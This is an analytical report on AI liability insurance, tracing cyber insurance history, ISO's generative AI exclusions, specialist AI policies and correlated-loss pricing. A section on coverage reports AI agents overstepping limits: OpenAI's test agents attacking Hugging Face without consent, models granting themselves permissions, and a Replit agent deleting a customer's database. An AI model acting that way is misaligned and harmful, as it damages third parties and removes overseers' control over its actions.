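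Many fire and car insurers shared the cost of research, while the very few nuclear insurers could keep the benefits of their own work. AI insurance has several competing sellers and no long-established body like IIHS, although Trout and colleagues want the industry to form or support one. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so if such a body persuaded them to fix a fault, most users would be safer, just as every buyer of a car benefits when its manufacturer strengthens the roof.

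A single powerful insurer could also hold back safety. Trout points out that courts often judge negligence by what an industry normally does. If one insurer covered every developer, expensive new safety research might raise that standard and make all its customers easier to sue. The insurer would want each developer to meet the existing standard but might prefer that the standard not rise. Trout therefore thinks strict liability would work better than negligence with a monopoly insurer, because the insurer would pay for the accident whatever the standard was.

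AI insurance most resembles directors' and officers' insurance in who buys it. The executives who decide whether to release a model early are also likely to influence the choice of insurer, and they could avoid one that asked them to delay the release. At NEIL, by contrast, an operator that resisted inspection would have to deal with the insurer's other owners, who would share the cost of any accident it had.

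The size of the policy also matters. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million would qualify, so its insurers have some reason to examine the company closely, but they have almost no past disasters from which to learn what to look for. The insurer of a small company that sells AI agents to banks will see plenty of similar claims, but a $10 million policy may not justify sending an engineer.

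## What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance pays when a company's computers fail or criminals break into them. It resembles AI insurance more closely than fire or nuclear cover does, because software changes every week, attackers keep looking for new ways in, and the first insurers had almost no claims to learn from. Their customers also relied on the same few suppliers. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) reports that European regulators now ask insurers to plan for the failure of a big cloud provider, although few events other than the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 have so far hit many policyholders at once.

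Cyber incidents almost always involve an attacker, while AI systems can also fail by accident. Accidents tend to be easier to predict, which might give AI insurers an advantage over cyber insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) concede this in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, but expect rapid changes in the technology to cancel the advantage in all but a few narrow uses.

### From silent cover to separate policies

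At first, companies had only "silent" cover for computer losses, under general liability or property policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded them. Insurers sometimes went to court to argue that these policies did not cover such losses.

*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) dates the first separate cyber insurance policies to around 1997. Their inventors disagreed about what to cover. An executive at Chubb expected claims about what companies published online, while Ty Sagalow at AIG wanted to cover income lost when attackers flood a website with traffic. To set a price, Sagalow compared such an attack to a fire and asked technology managers how often an attack might happen and how long it would last. He later called the result "a complete guess". AIG reportedly sold $100 million of cover at a profit, with a loss ratio of only 11%.

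New laws then increased demand for cyber insurance. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone stole their personal data, and more than half the states had similar laws by 2007. People who learned of a theft could sue. In a 2015 study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, a breached company's legal costs averaged $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims.

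Meanwhile, insurers were removing these losses from their general policies. CSIS describes how the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for electronic data and cyber losses through the 2000s and 2010s. Its exclusion for data breaches dates from 2014. It was 2020 and 2021 before Lloyd's of London made insurers in its market state in every policy whether they covered cyber losses. Silent cover therefore survived for more than twenty years after the first separate policy. Cyber exclusions developed alongside the new cyber product, even though insurers now excluding AI sometimes cite cyber as the example they are following.

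Worldwide premiums for separate cyber policies grew from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $16 billion in 2025, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) call cyber insurance "thriving" and expect AI cover to develop similarly. They may be right about sales, but an insurer can profit from customers whose security never improves.

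### How inspections gave way to questionnaires

Some of the first cyber insurers inspected their customers closely. Woods and Wolff report that AIG took 25% off the premium if an outside association had audited and certified the customer's security. The broker InsureTrust tested its clients' networks and advised on how to rebuild them. In 2000 one insurer estimated that the best companies in the business spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping customers avoid losses.

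High profits then attracted more insurers, and companies bought from whichever one had the shortest questionnaire and required the fewest security measures. An insurer that required an audit would have lost customers to one that only required a form. Insurers also had little financial reason to be strict, because claims were low relative to premiums. As late as 2018, the median loss ratio for American cyber policies was 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance in general.

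Many people had expected cyber insurance to improve security. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the hope was that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, give discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their list of recommended measures every year, much faster than a government could.

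Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurance did little to improve security. Insurers might ask in a questionnaire whether a company encrypts its data and uses multi-factor authentication. The company could truthfully answer yes to both even if it had encrypted the data badly and left some old accounts without multi-factor authentication. Insurers rarely checked such details, so they mostly set prices by a company's revenue and sector rather than its security.

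Insurers also had trouble learning which measures to demand. The anaesthetists who studied malpractice claims could read in the files what had gone wrong, but cyber insurers often couldn't, because their lawyers sometimes avoided recording which safeguards were missing for fear of creating evidence of negligence. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped customers limit their liability without doing much to reduce the risk of an attack.

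Insurers did change how companies responded to cyberattacks. Most gave customers a list of approved specialists, negotiated lower fees with those specialists and compared the quality of their work across many claims. A small company with no security staff benefits greatly from having an expert to call when it is attacked, though this help comes only after the attackers have got in.

According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff also charge that insurers helped finance ransomware. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them, and many policies reimburse the payment. If insurance lets more victims pay, or pay more, the crime becomes more profitable and criminals attack more companies, including uninsured ones. CSIS says only that insurers "arguably" had this effect. Measuring it would require knowing what the victims would have done without insurance. A company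 that loses $1 million for every week its factory stands idle might pay a $500,000 ransom even if it were uninsured.

### What changed after the ransomware losses

Ransomware made lax underwriting expensive. The median loss ratio among the largest American cyber insurers rose from 23.4% in 2018 to 76.9% in 2021, according to Woods and Wolff. One insurer said it overhauled its approach after heavy losses in 2020, but that the new model came "from my understanding and not from real data".

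Besides raising prices, insurers began to refuse cover to companies that lacked certain safeguards, usually multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. Endpoint detection is software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack. Trout considers insurers' agreement on these two measures proof that they can find safeguards that last even as the threat changes.

Insurers' security requirements came late, though. Trout and colleagues argue that if reinsurers had insisted on minimum requirements earlier, multi-factor authentication would have spread sooner and the surge in ransomware would have done less damage. That is plausible, since the technology was available long before 2020. But criminals might have exploited another weakness instead, such as unpatched software.

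The improvement in loss ratios in 2022 does not by itself show that the stricter terms made customers safer. Loss ratios fell at nine of the thirteen large insurers for which Woods and Wolff give figures in both years, but an insurer can halve its loss ratio by doubling its prices, even if its customers suffer as many attacks as before. The war in Ukraine also disrupted some ransomware gangs that year. Woods and Wolff thought it too early to say whether better security incentives had contributed to the improvement.

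Insurers' loss ratios also varied widely, from 9% at Arch to 131% at AIG in Woods and Wolff's figures for 2021. A year later, Arch's ratio had risen to 52% and AIG's had fallen to 48%, which suggests that luck played a part. Skill could also explain some of the variation, if better underwriters choose safer customers or make them safer.

More direct evidence comes from insurers that scan their customers' systems over the internet. One such firm told customers about weak points that ransomware gangs were exploiting, and reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. Other insurers' ransomware claims were rising during that period. But the firm was describing its own product over six months, and Woods and Wolff quote the figure without a number of claims or a comparison group. If claims fell from 20 to 7, for example, chance could explain a good part of the drop.

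Another firm found that customers using Google Workspace, a package of email and office software, had the fewest incidents. Google's security may be the reason. But companies that choose Workspace may be younger and have fewer old servers for criminals to attack, in which case moving an older company to Workspace would help less than the comparison suggests.

Surveys show that insurance at least affects spending. Pain and Romanosky cite one from 2024 in which 76% of companies said they had invested more in security to apply for cover. The figure matches one in a survey of 5,000 IT managers published that year by Sophos, which sells security software and so gains if companies believe insurance requires more of it. The survey also relied on what managers said they spent, and some of them would have bought the same software anyway.

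It is easier to show that multi-factor authentication works than that insurers deserve credit for its use. In 2023 Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity, and estimated that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of a takeover by about 99%. That same year, the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their later claims, and found that companies using it widely were only about 30% less likely to suffer a successful attack. Both companies sell products or advice related to their findings. The results are compatible because Microsoft measured the risk to individual accounts, while Marsh McLennan measured the risk to whole companies. If a company protects 495 of its 500 accounts, an attacker can still try the other five, or look for a software flaw that can be exploited without a password.

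Marsh McLennan's figure is also a correlation. Companies that protect every account probably do other things well, such as installing updates promptly, so that protection may explain only part of the 30%.

Better evidence should be possible because policies renew on different dates. When an insurer starts requiring a safeguard in January, customers that renew in December go eleven months longer without the requirement than those that renew in January. If renewal dates are unrelated to security, the difference in break-ins between the two groups would be a fair measure of the requirement's effect. None of the studies above made this comparison.

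Insurers' requirements after 2020 probably pushed many companies to adopt a safeguard that works, but nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented. Any effect was also limited to companies that bought insurance. Pain and Romanosky estimate that only about 10% of small and medium-sized businesses worldwide have cyber insurance.

### A false answer about multi-factor authentication

A requirement matters more if customers believe that the insurer will enforce it. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers gave them a reason to.

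That April, Travelers insured International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The company had stated in writing that it required multi-factor authentication for administrators and others with special access to its systems. In May, criminals attacked the company with ransomware. Travelers investigated and concluded that the company had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, which filters traffic into the network, and not on its servers. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, or treat it as if it had never existed. The company agreed to the rescission within about two months, so the court never ruled on whether the statement was false.

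Rescission is harsher than the British penalty for a breached warranty, which suspends cover only until the customer remedies the breach. International Control Services lost its protection against every kind of cyber loss, including losses unrelated to passwords. Other companies that heard about the case, and the brokers who help them fill in the forms, had good reason to check their answers.

But the threat of rescission did not protect the manufacturer itself. Within weeks of the attack, investigators found a gap that a technician could have found in April by looking at the servers' settings. If the insurer had made that check a condition of the sale, the manufacturer might have fixed the gap before the attack.

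An insurer that can rescind a policy later has less reason to pay for such a check. Suppose a hundred customers give the same false answer, each pays a $30,000 premium, and criminals attack five of them (invented figures). If the insurer rescinds those five policies, it refunds $150,000 and avoids five large claims. It keeps $2.85 million from the other 95, whose false answers it never discovers. Real insurers can't count on this, because some courts would refuse to rescind and brokers would warn clients about an insurer that rescinded often. Still, Woods and Wolff suggest that insurers who can already scan their customers may keep using questionnaires partly because written answers help in disputes over claims.

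Since 2014, more than twenty security companies have offered warranties on their own products that promise money if a customer suffers an attack. These companies can watch how customers use the product, and Woods and Wolff found that they impose stricter security conditions than insurers do. The warranties also cover very little. At a conference, a salesperson told one of the two researchers, as praise for the product, that his company had never paid out on its warranty. Strict conditions and narrow cover would explain this just as well.

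### Whether better verification would have been enough

CSIS accepts most of Schwarcz and Wolff's history but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In its view, cyber insurers failed to improve security because they had no way to verify what customers told them, no pooled incident data, and no agreed standards that an outsider could audit. AI insurers that had all three from the start might succeed.

Trout thinks cyber insurers have already begun to solve the first problem. They now scan customers continuously instead of relying only on a yearly form, and some get data directly from cloud providers. But CSIS says that cyber insurers never acquired tools for seeing inside a customer's security. They disagree partly about what counts as inside. A scan from the internet can find a server left open to anyone, but it can't detect whether three administrators share a password. Pain and Romanosky wrote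 in March 2026 that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risk, partly because they see little of their clients' internal systems. A cloud provider can see more, including whether multi-factor authentication is switched on, but insurers have offered such arrangements to only some customers. Google's was at first open only to American companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion.

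The early history complicates CSIS's argument because insurers had auditors around 2000 and dropped them when competition increased. The lack of verification was therefore partly the industry's own choice. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that AI insurers could face the same competitive pressure.

Cyber insurers were also late to pool their data. Several large ones formed a company to do so, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to find sharing easier. A record of how often a chatbot invents facts doesn't help criminals or expose anyone's personal details, and such data goes out of date within months, so an insurer gives up little commercial advantage by sharing it. But as the data ages, it also becomes somewhat less useful for preventing accidents.

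AI does seem easier to verify than cybersecurity in one important respect. A tester can put an AI agent through ten thousand conversations in an afternoon and count its mistakes, whereas nobody can stage ten thousand realistic attacks on a company's working network. Data from model suppliers would also help. Trout and his colleagues at AIUC have a commercial interest in this argument, since their company sells insurance based on such tests, but the technical point doesn't depend on trusting them.

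Yet cyber insurers could have tested more by hiring professional hackers to attack each applicant's network, a service companies have bought for decades. Most relied on questionnaires because tests cost money and annoyed customers. Cheaper AI tests would reduce this problem, and requirements from reinsurers or regulators would reduce it further, because customers couldn't avoid the test by changing insurers.

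Good tests also wouldn't stop an insurer from spending on lawyers when lawyers reduce its claims more cheaply than safeguards do. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about this, and says that only public policy can fix it. He says laws that require companies to disclose breaches have made it harder to hide them, so insurers and their customers put more effort into preventing harm. All three want governments to require more disclosure about AI, and Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require audits and tests directly. They point out that the United States didn't pass a broad law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, and they don't want to wait that long again.

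Cyber insurers made most of their progress with small companies. These tend to use the same standard software, so an insurer that scans thousands of them can see which weaknesses lead to claims. Large companies build their own systems, and there are too few of them for the same methods to work. AI insurers can expect a similar split. Thousands of businesses will run customer-service agents on the same few models, and their insurers could learn quickly which safeguards prevent claims. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and each has its own methods and secrets, so an insurer can't learn what makes one of them dangerous by scanning the others.

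## What AI cover is sold and what insurers exclude

Insurers took more than twenty years to move cyber losses out of silent cover, in which policies don't mention the risk. They are moving faster with AI. Some already sell policies that name AI losses, and others have permission to exclude those losses from ordinary policies. For now, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers bear is still silent, according to an estimate by the broker Aon in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI gives the same share, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. Aon and AIUC would both profit from those sales, and risk that policies don't mention is hard to measure, so the figure is a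 rough estimate at best.

### The standard exclusions

American businesses commonly buy general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages someone's property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, published standard generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to these policies from January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Verisk's description of the three main forms. The examples below are invented.

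| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI | A claim the insurer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) | A shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | The chatbot falsely calls a competitor a fraud |
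| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work | A deck collapses a year after a builder used AI to design its supports |

ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. The definition appears in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), an article from Big “I”, an association of insurance agents.

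The exclusion could apply even when AI isn't the main cause of the harm. If a builder uses AI only for a single estimate, and that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could still apply the exclusion, according to a researcher quoted by Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

These forms matter less to the start-up that sells customer-service agents to banks. Its clients are most likely to sue over money they lost through bad advice, which general liability insurance usually doesn't cover. The start-up needs errors and omissions insurance, which pays for professional mistakes. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for this type of policy and for directors' and officers' insurance. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and CSIS points out that Berkley could therefore invoke it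 even if a plaintiff only alleged that AI was involved. It also excludes claims about a customer's own AI policies and procedures. With this exclusion in its policy, the start-up would have no cover for its main product, however thoroughly it tested the product.

The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are also narrowing cover in less obvious ways, through revised definitions and questions on application forms. Some set a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. For example, a $10 million policy might pay no more than $500,000 for losses caused by AI.

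Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents. The existing definition probably includes most agents, because they run on models that write text and code. A separate form would still help an insurer cover chatbots that only answer questions while excluding agents that move money.

### Permission to exclude is not exclusion

American insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it. In April 2026 The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI losses, according to CSIS. The data firm Insuraviews found that regulators had approved a little over 41% of filings from January to late April and refused fewer than 1%, according to Big “I”. The two approval rates are compatible if most of the other filings in Insuraviews' data were still waiting for a decision.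 When regulators refused a filing, they objected to overly broad wording, missing definitions or conflicts with new state AI laws.

An approved exclusion may never appear in a policy. Big "I" calls it a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer can save for high-risk customers. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusion, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. An AIG spokesman later said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically.

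A widely repeated count of 2,369 exclusions should be read with the same caution. It comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes reports that the company's researchers found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were "in force". That presumably means that an insurer may now use the form in that state. Bloomberg Law describes the 2,369 as exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies, but Trades Coverage also counted other kinds of policy. An insurer that files one form in forty states creates at least forty records, so the count doesn't show how many insurers want to exclude AI, let alone how many customers have lost cover. CSIS says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

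Insurers appear to have started using these exclusions. The broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is "beginning to appear" on policies. The headline of Rosanes (2026) is *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, but thousands would be a small share of the millions of general liability policies that American businesses hold. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. Bloomberg Law's guide, written after Anthropic's stock-market filing, still called the rollout "limited". A Verisk executive who helped write the forms said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

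### Marsh's objection

In October 2026 Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, wrote that exclusions would make cover less certain and cause more disputes. He said Marsh would advise clients to buy cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions and wanted a more nuanced approach.

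Marsh represents buyers and earns money by arranging their insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad. But its concern about disputes is reasonable, because almost every office program now contains some AI, and an insurer and its customer could spend years arguing over whether a loss "arose out of" the AI.

If insurers gave in to Marsh and left AI in their ordinary policies, the start-up would keep its cover but still not have to pass any test. Competition for Marsh's clients could preserve this silent cover, at least until large claims arrived. Studer did accept that insurers, brokers and clients need to work out how to handle new risks from agents that make their own decisions.

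### Policies that name AI

Specialist insurers differ in what triggers a payout. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. In an example from CSIS, Munich Re evaluates a tool that screens mortgage applications, then insures its performance. Suppose the maker promises a lender that the tool will misread no more than 1% of applications, and it misreads 3% (invented figures). The maker owes the lender compensation, and a performance policy can reimburse the maker. The insurer can check this loss by counting errors, without anyone having to prove negligence in court.

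Armilla's liability cover includes a performance test. When Armilla launched it in 2025, the Financial Times reported that it would pay for lawsuits if an AI tool had performed worse than it did at the start. The policy might therefore pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it might not pay for wrong answers from a chatbot that stayed at 95%.

AIUC covers harm caused by AI agents that businesses deploy. Its AIUC-1 certificate is the clearest example of a continuing safety condition, because it requires the buyer to keep passing tests every quarter. Munich Re and Armilla also examine a system before they cover it, which lets them turn away bad ones, but this examination can't detect a fault that appears later.

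Testudo, a British AI insurer affiliated with Lloyd's of London and known for its data on lawsuits, found that the total number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Such data can help an insurer set a price for a whole industry, but an insurer can't tell from them whether a start-up's agent is safer than its competitor's. An insurer that relied on them alone would give the start-up no reason to make its agent safer.

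According to CSIS, these specialist products cover at most $25–50 million per customer. That would be enough for the start-up, which wants $10 million, but a large bank with agents in every branch might need far more.

Established insurers are also beginning to add AI cover. CFC wrote it into seven of its product lines in June 2026. Underwriters at Beazley now ask customers how they govern AI before covering them. These questions are a weak safety condition, as cyber insurers' questionnaires were.

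Even a policy that explicitly covers AI may not cover the system a customer uses. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the supplier retires that model, the customer may have no cover for the replacement until the insurer agrees, and the insurer can ask for a new test first. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Taken literally, this would exclude most chatbots, because even their developers can't fully explain their answers.

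### Cover for OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest developers need much higher limits. The disputed figure of up to $300 million for OpenAI's cover dates from October 2025. CSIS still used it in 2026 and put the visible ceiling for frontier developers in the low hundreds of millions. OpenAI may have bought more since, but recent industry statements suggest that it couldn't have bought nearly enough. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says that the biggest AI companies would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Studer agrees that capacity is too low but says this is changing.

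Both developers have also explored captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive can help a developer organise its reserves, but the developer still funds the claims unless the captive buys reinsurance.

According to National Law Review, Anthropic said in its autumn 2026 stock-market filing that its existing insurance may not cover all its losses from misuse, from its models' own behaviour or from their use in high-risk settings. The company also said it may be unable to buy some AI cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

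Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in the newsletter thezvi. The total is more than 400 times OpenAI's reported cover. Anthropic could therefore pay, without insurance, the unexpected $20 billion that Trout used to test whether developers were judgment-proof. But it also owes around $450 billion under cloud computing contracts over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of them. After a disaster that drove away its customers, victims might have to compete with those suppliers for what was left.

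A company with $130 billion may buy a $300 million policy to show regulators and investors that an outsider has assessed its risks, since it doesn't need the payout to survive a lawsuit.

Executives may care more about directors' and officers' insurance, since it protects their own money. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, has suggested that this cover could strengthen the industry's voluntary agreement on safety controls. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to refuse to cover the executives. This risk might persuade executives to fix the problem, or to discourage written reports, as some lawyers in cyber insurance have done.

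Developers also leave much of the risk with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to CSIS. If a start-up paid OpenAI $60,000 a year and a false answer from the model cost it $2 million in damages, it could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. If the start-up's own insurer had excluded AI, it would have to cover the other $1.94 million itself. OpenAI and Anthropic do protect customers against intellectual property claims.

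### Who would have paid for the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking part in a test. OpenAI hadn't sold the agents to anyone for that purpose, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to the test. Ordinary insurance wording doesn't fit such an event well. The two companies' policies are private, so any view of what they cover has to rely on typical terms.

Hugging Face would claim first on its own cyber policy. Cyber policies commonly pay to investigate a break-in, restore data and replace lost income. It shouldn't matter whether a person or a program broke in, unless the policy requires a human attacker or excludes AI. After paying, the insurer could try to recover its money from OpenAI, which would then claim on its own insurance.

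| OpenAI's policy | Why it might pay | Why the insurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | OpenAI harmed an outsider by accident | Damage to data often doesn't count as property damage, and CG 40 47, if attached, could exclude it anyway |
| Errors and omissions | OpenAI failed to contain its agents | It was testing its own product, not serving a client |
| Cyber | The loss came from a break-in | Liability cover often concerns the customer's own network, not an attack on someone else's |
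| Directors' and officers' | Investors might sue executives for poor oversight | It wouldn't pay Hugging Face's claim against the company |
| Cover for emerging AI risks | The harm came from AI | The policy might cover only products in use, not internal tests |

OpenAI might therefore have five policies and still find that none clearly applied. National Law Review warns of this kind of "finger-pointing" between insurers after an AI loss. The specialist AI policy seems the most likely to apply, but only if it covers unreleased models.

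Suppose a policy covers harm that users of a model cause. The better reading is that OpenAI was using the model when the agents went rogue, since it chose to run them, just as a driver is still using a car when its brakes fail. OpenAI would then be covered unless another term excluded the loss. The agents themselves weren't users in the ordinary sense, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can hold a policy or owe damages, so the insurer might argue that nobody was using the model and refuse to pay.

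Liability policies normally don't pay for harm that the customer intended. Insurers may argue that harm from AI isn't an accident when a company deployed the AI on purpose, according to National Law Review. This argument looks weak for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI meant to run a test, not to attack another company. Insurers already distinguish a company from a dishonest employee who acts without its knowledge, and they could write a similar rule for AI agents.

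The word "unauthorised" may cause more trouble. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Bloomberg Law, describes models "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". An agent that breaks into a stranger's network clearly has no permission, but the Replit agent that deleted a customer's database already had access to it. If the customer's cyber policy pays only for unauthorised access, the insurer could argue that the agent's access was authorised, even though the deletion wasn't.

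Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case showed how courts would interpret AI exclusions. An insurer could avoid much of the argument over coverage by explicitly covering attacks by a customer's own AI agents, including during tests. Before selling such a policy, it would have good reason to ask how the customer isolates its agents and who can shut them down.

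### Do insurers set standards yet?

CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal". It cites a Geneva Association table showing whether eight kinds of corporate insurance cover 14 AI risks. Coverage is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90. This count overstates the withdrawal, because no company needs all eight policies to cover the same loss. For example, employment practices insurance may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool, according to the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). The exclusion of that risk from the employer's property policy therefore makes little difference.

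Most insurers seem to be neither withdrawing from AI nor setting standards for it, the two responses that CSIS contrasts. They still cover AI silently and collect little information about how customers use it, according to a mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in its market. The standards come from a small group of sellers whose coverage limits are too low to matter much to a frontier developer.

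If insurers start using their exclusions widely, the effect on safety will depend on the customer. A rich company would have to pay for its own accidents and might become more careful. A start-up would be unable to pay a large claim, or it might give up on its AI agent. No insurer would check the company's safeguards in any of these cases.

Insuraviews' presenters expect insurers to develop two kinds of AI exclusion, much as they did in cyber insurance. One would exclude AI completely, and the other would restore cover for AI that the customer had disclosed and that an outsider could audit. The second kind might cover losses from the start-up's agent only if the start-up kept complete logs and had a person approve every payment above $1,000. The start-up would then have a strong reason to take both precautions, and its insurer could check the records to see whether it had.

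## Why correlated and unbounded losses defeat insurance

Most specialist AI policies pay at most $50 million, and many insurers would rather exclude AI than cover it. Some of this caution should fade as insurers learn more about the technology. But AI losses could also be enormous, or hit thousands of customers in the same week, and insurers can't solve that problem by testing customers' chatbots more carefully.

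### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025) used them to assess generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurable risk needs | Main difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, in a pattern insurers can identify | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
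| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the largest loss | Faulty code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Losses happen often enough to estimate | Insurers have little data so far |
| Information asymmetry | The customer doesn't know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI |
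| Premiums | The price covers the insurer's costs, and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits are high enough for customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Cover for harmful or biased content may be unacceptable |
| Law | The law permits the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

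Generative AI fails three criteria outright: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) singles out these three in its summary. When reporting the results, CSIS gives the same three in its main text but contradicts this in its key judgments, which replace average loss with loss frequency. The Geneva Association is fairly hopeful about frequency, since it expects enough losses in the medium term for insurers to make estimates. It kept the same assessments in a later version of the report (Geneva Association, 2026).

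The association calls its judgments "inherently subjective", and each one covers a whole technology. It considers older AI systems, which classify data or make predictions for a narrow purpose, fairly insurable.

The verdict on average loss seems the most open to dispute. CSIS supports it with four sums, ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic, and attributes them all to a system confidently generating false content. But these cases have little in common. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million because criminals deliberately imitated its executives with AI, and Anthropic's settlement was about copyright. A car insurer's losses would also vary hugely if it grouped scratched bumpers with motorway pile-ups. An insurer that covered only one kind of AI failure might find a much steadier average.

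Information asymmetry is the problem that better tests could reduce most. The association surveyed 600 companies and found that the ones that used generative AI most often, or had already suffered severe failures with it, were more eager to buy insurance. This causes adverse selection only if insurers can't identify these companies. An insurer that can measure usage and past failures can charge these companies more.

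AI catastrophes fail the maximum possible loss criterion even though every policy has a limit. An insurer can lose far more than one limit if thousands of customers claim at once, and any harm above the limits remains uninsured.

### When pooling stops working

Insurers rely on one customer's bad luck being offset by another's good luck. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year (invented figures). It expects 100 claims, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is

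√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $10 million

The insurer can prepare for that much variation with a modest amount of capital.

Now suppose every pair of customers has a correlation of 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always claim together. If one customer claims, the chance that another does so rises from 1% to about 6%. The standard deviation becomes

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.05)) × $1 million ≈ $223 million

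The expected total is still $100 million. The variation grows so much because each customer's losses are correlated with those of 9,999 others, so even weak correlations between pairs of customers add up to a large effect on the total.

A correlation of 0.05 could arise if about 49 customers claim in an ordinary year but about 1,070 claim in one year out of twenty, when something goes wrong for many of them at once. An insurer has a 60% chance of selling these policies for ten years without a bad year. It would then estimate its claims at about $49 million a year, less than half the true average.

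In the worst case, one fault triggers every policy, so the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The table compares the three cases, assuming that the insurer holds enough capital to cover a one-in-200-year loss and that its investors want a return of 8% a year.

| | Independent claims | Correlation of 0.05 | One fault triggers all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
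| Standard deviation | $10 million | $223 million | $995 million |
| One-in-200-year loss | $126 million | $1.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of capital | $2 million | $80 million | $790 million |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $10,200 | $18,000 | $89,000 |

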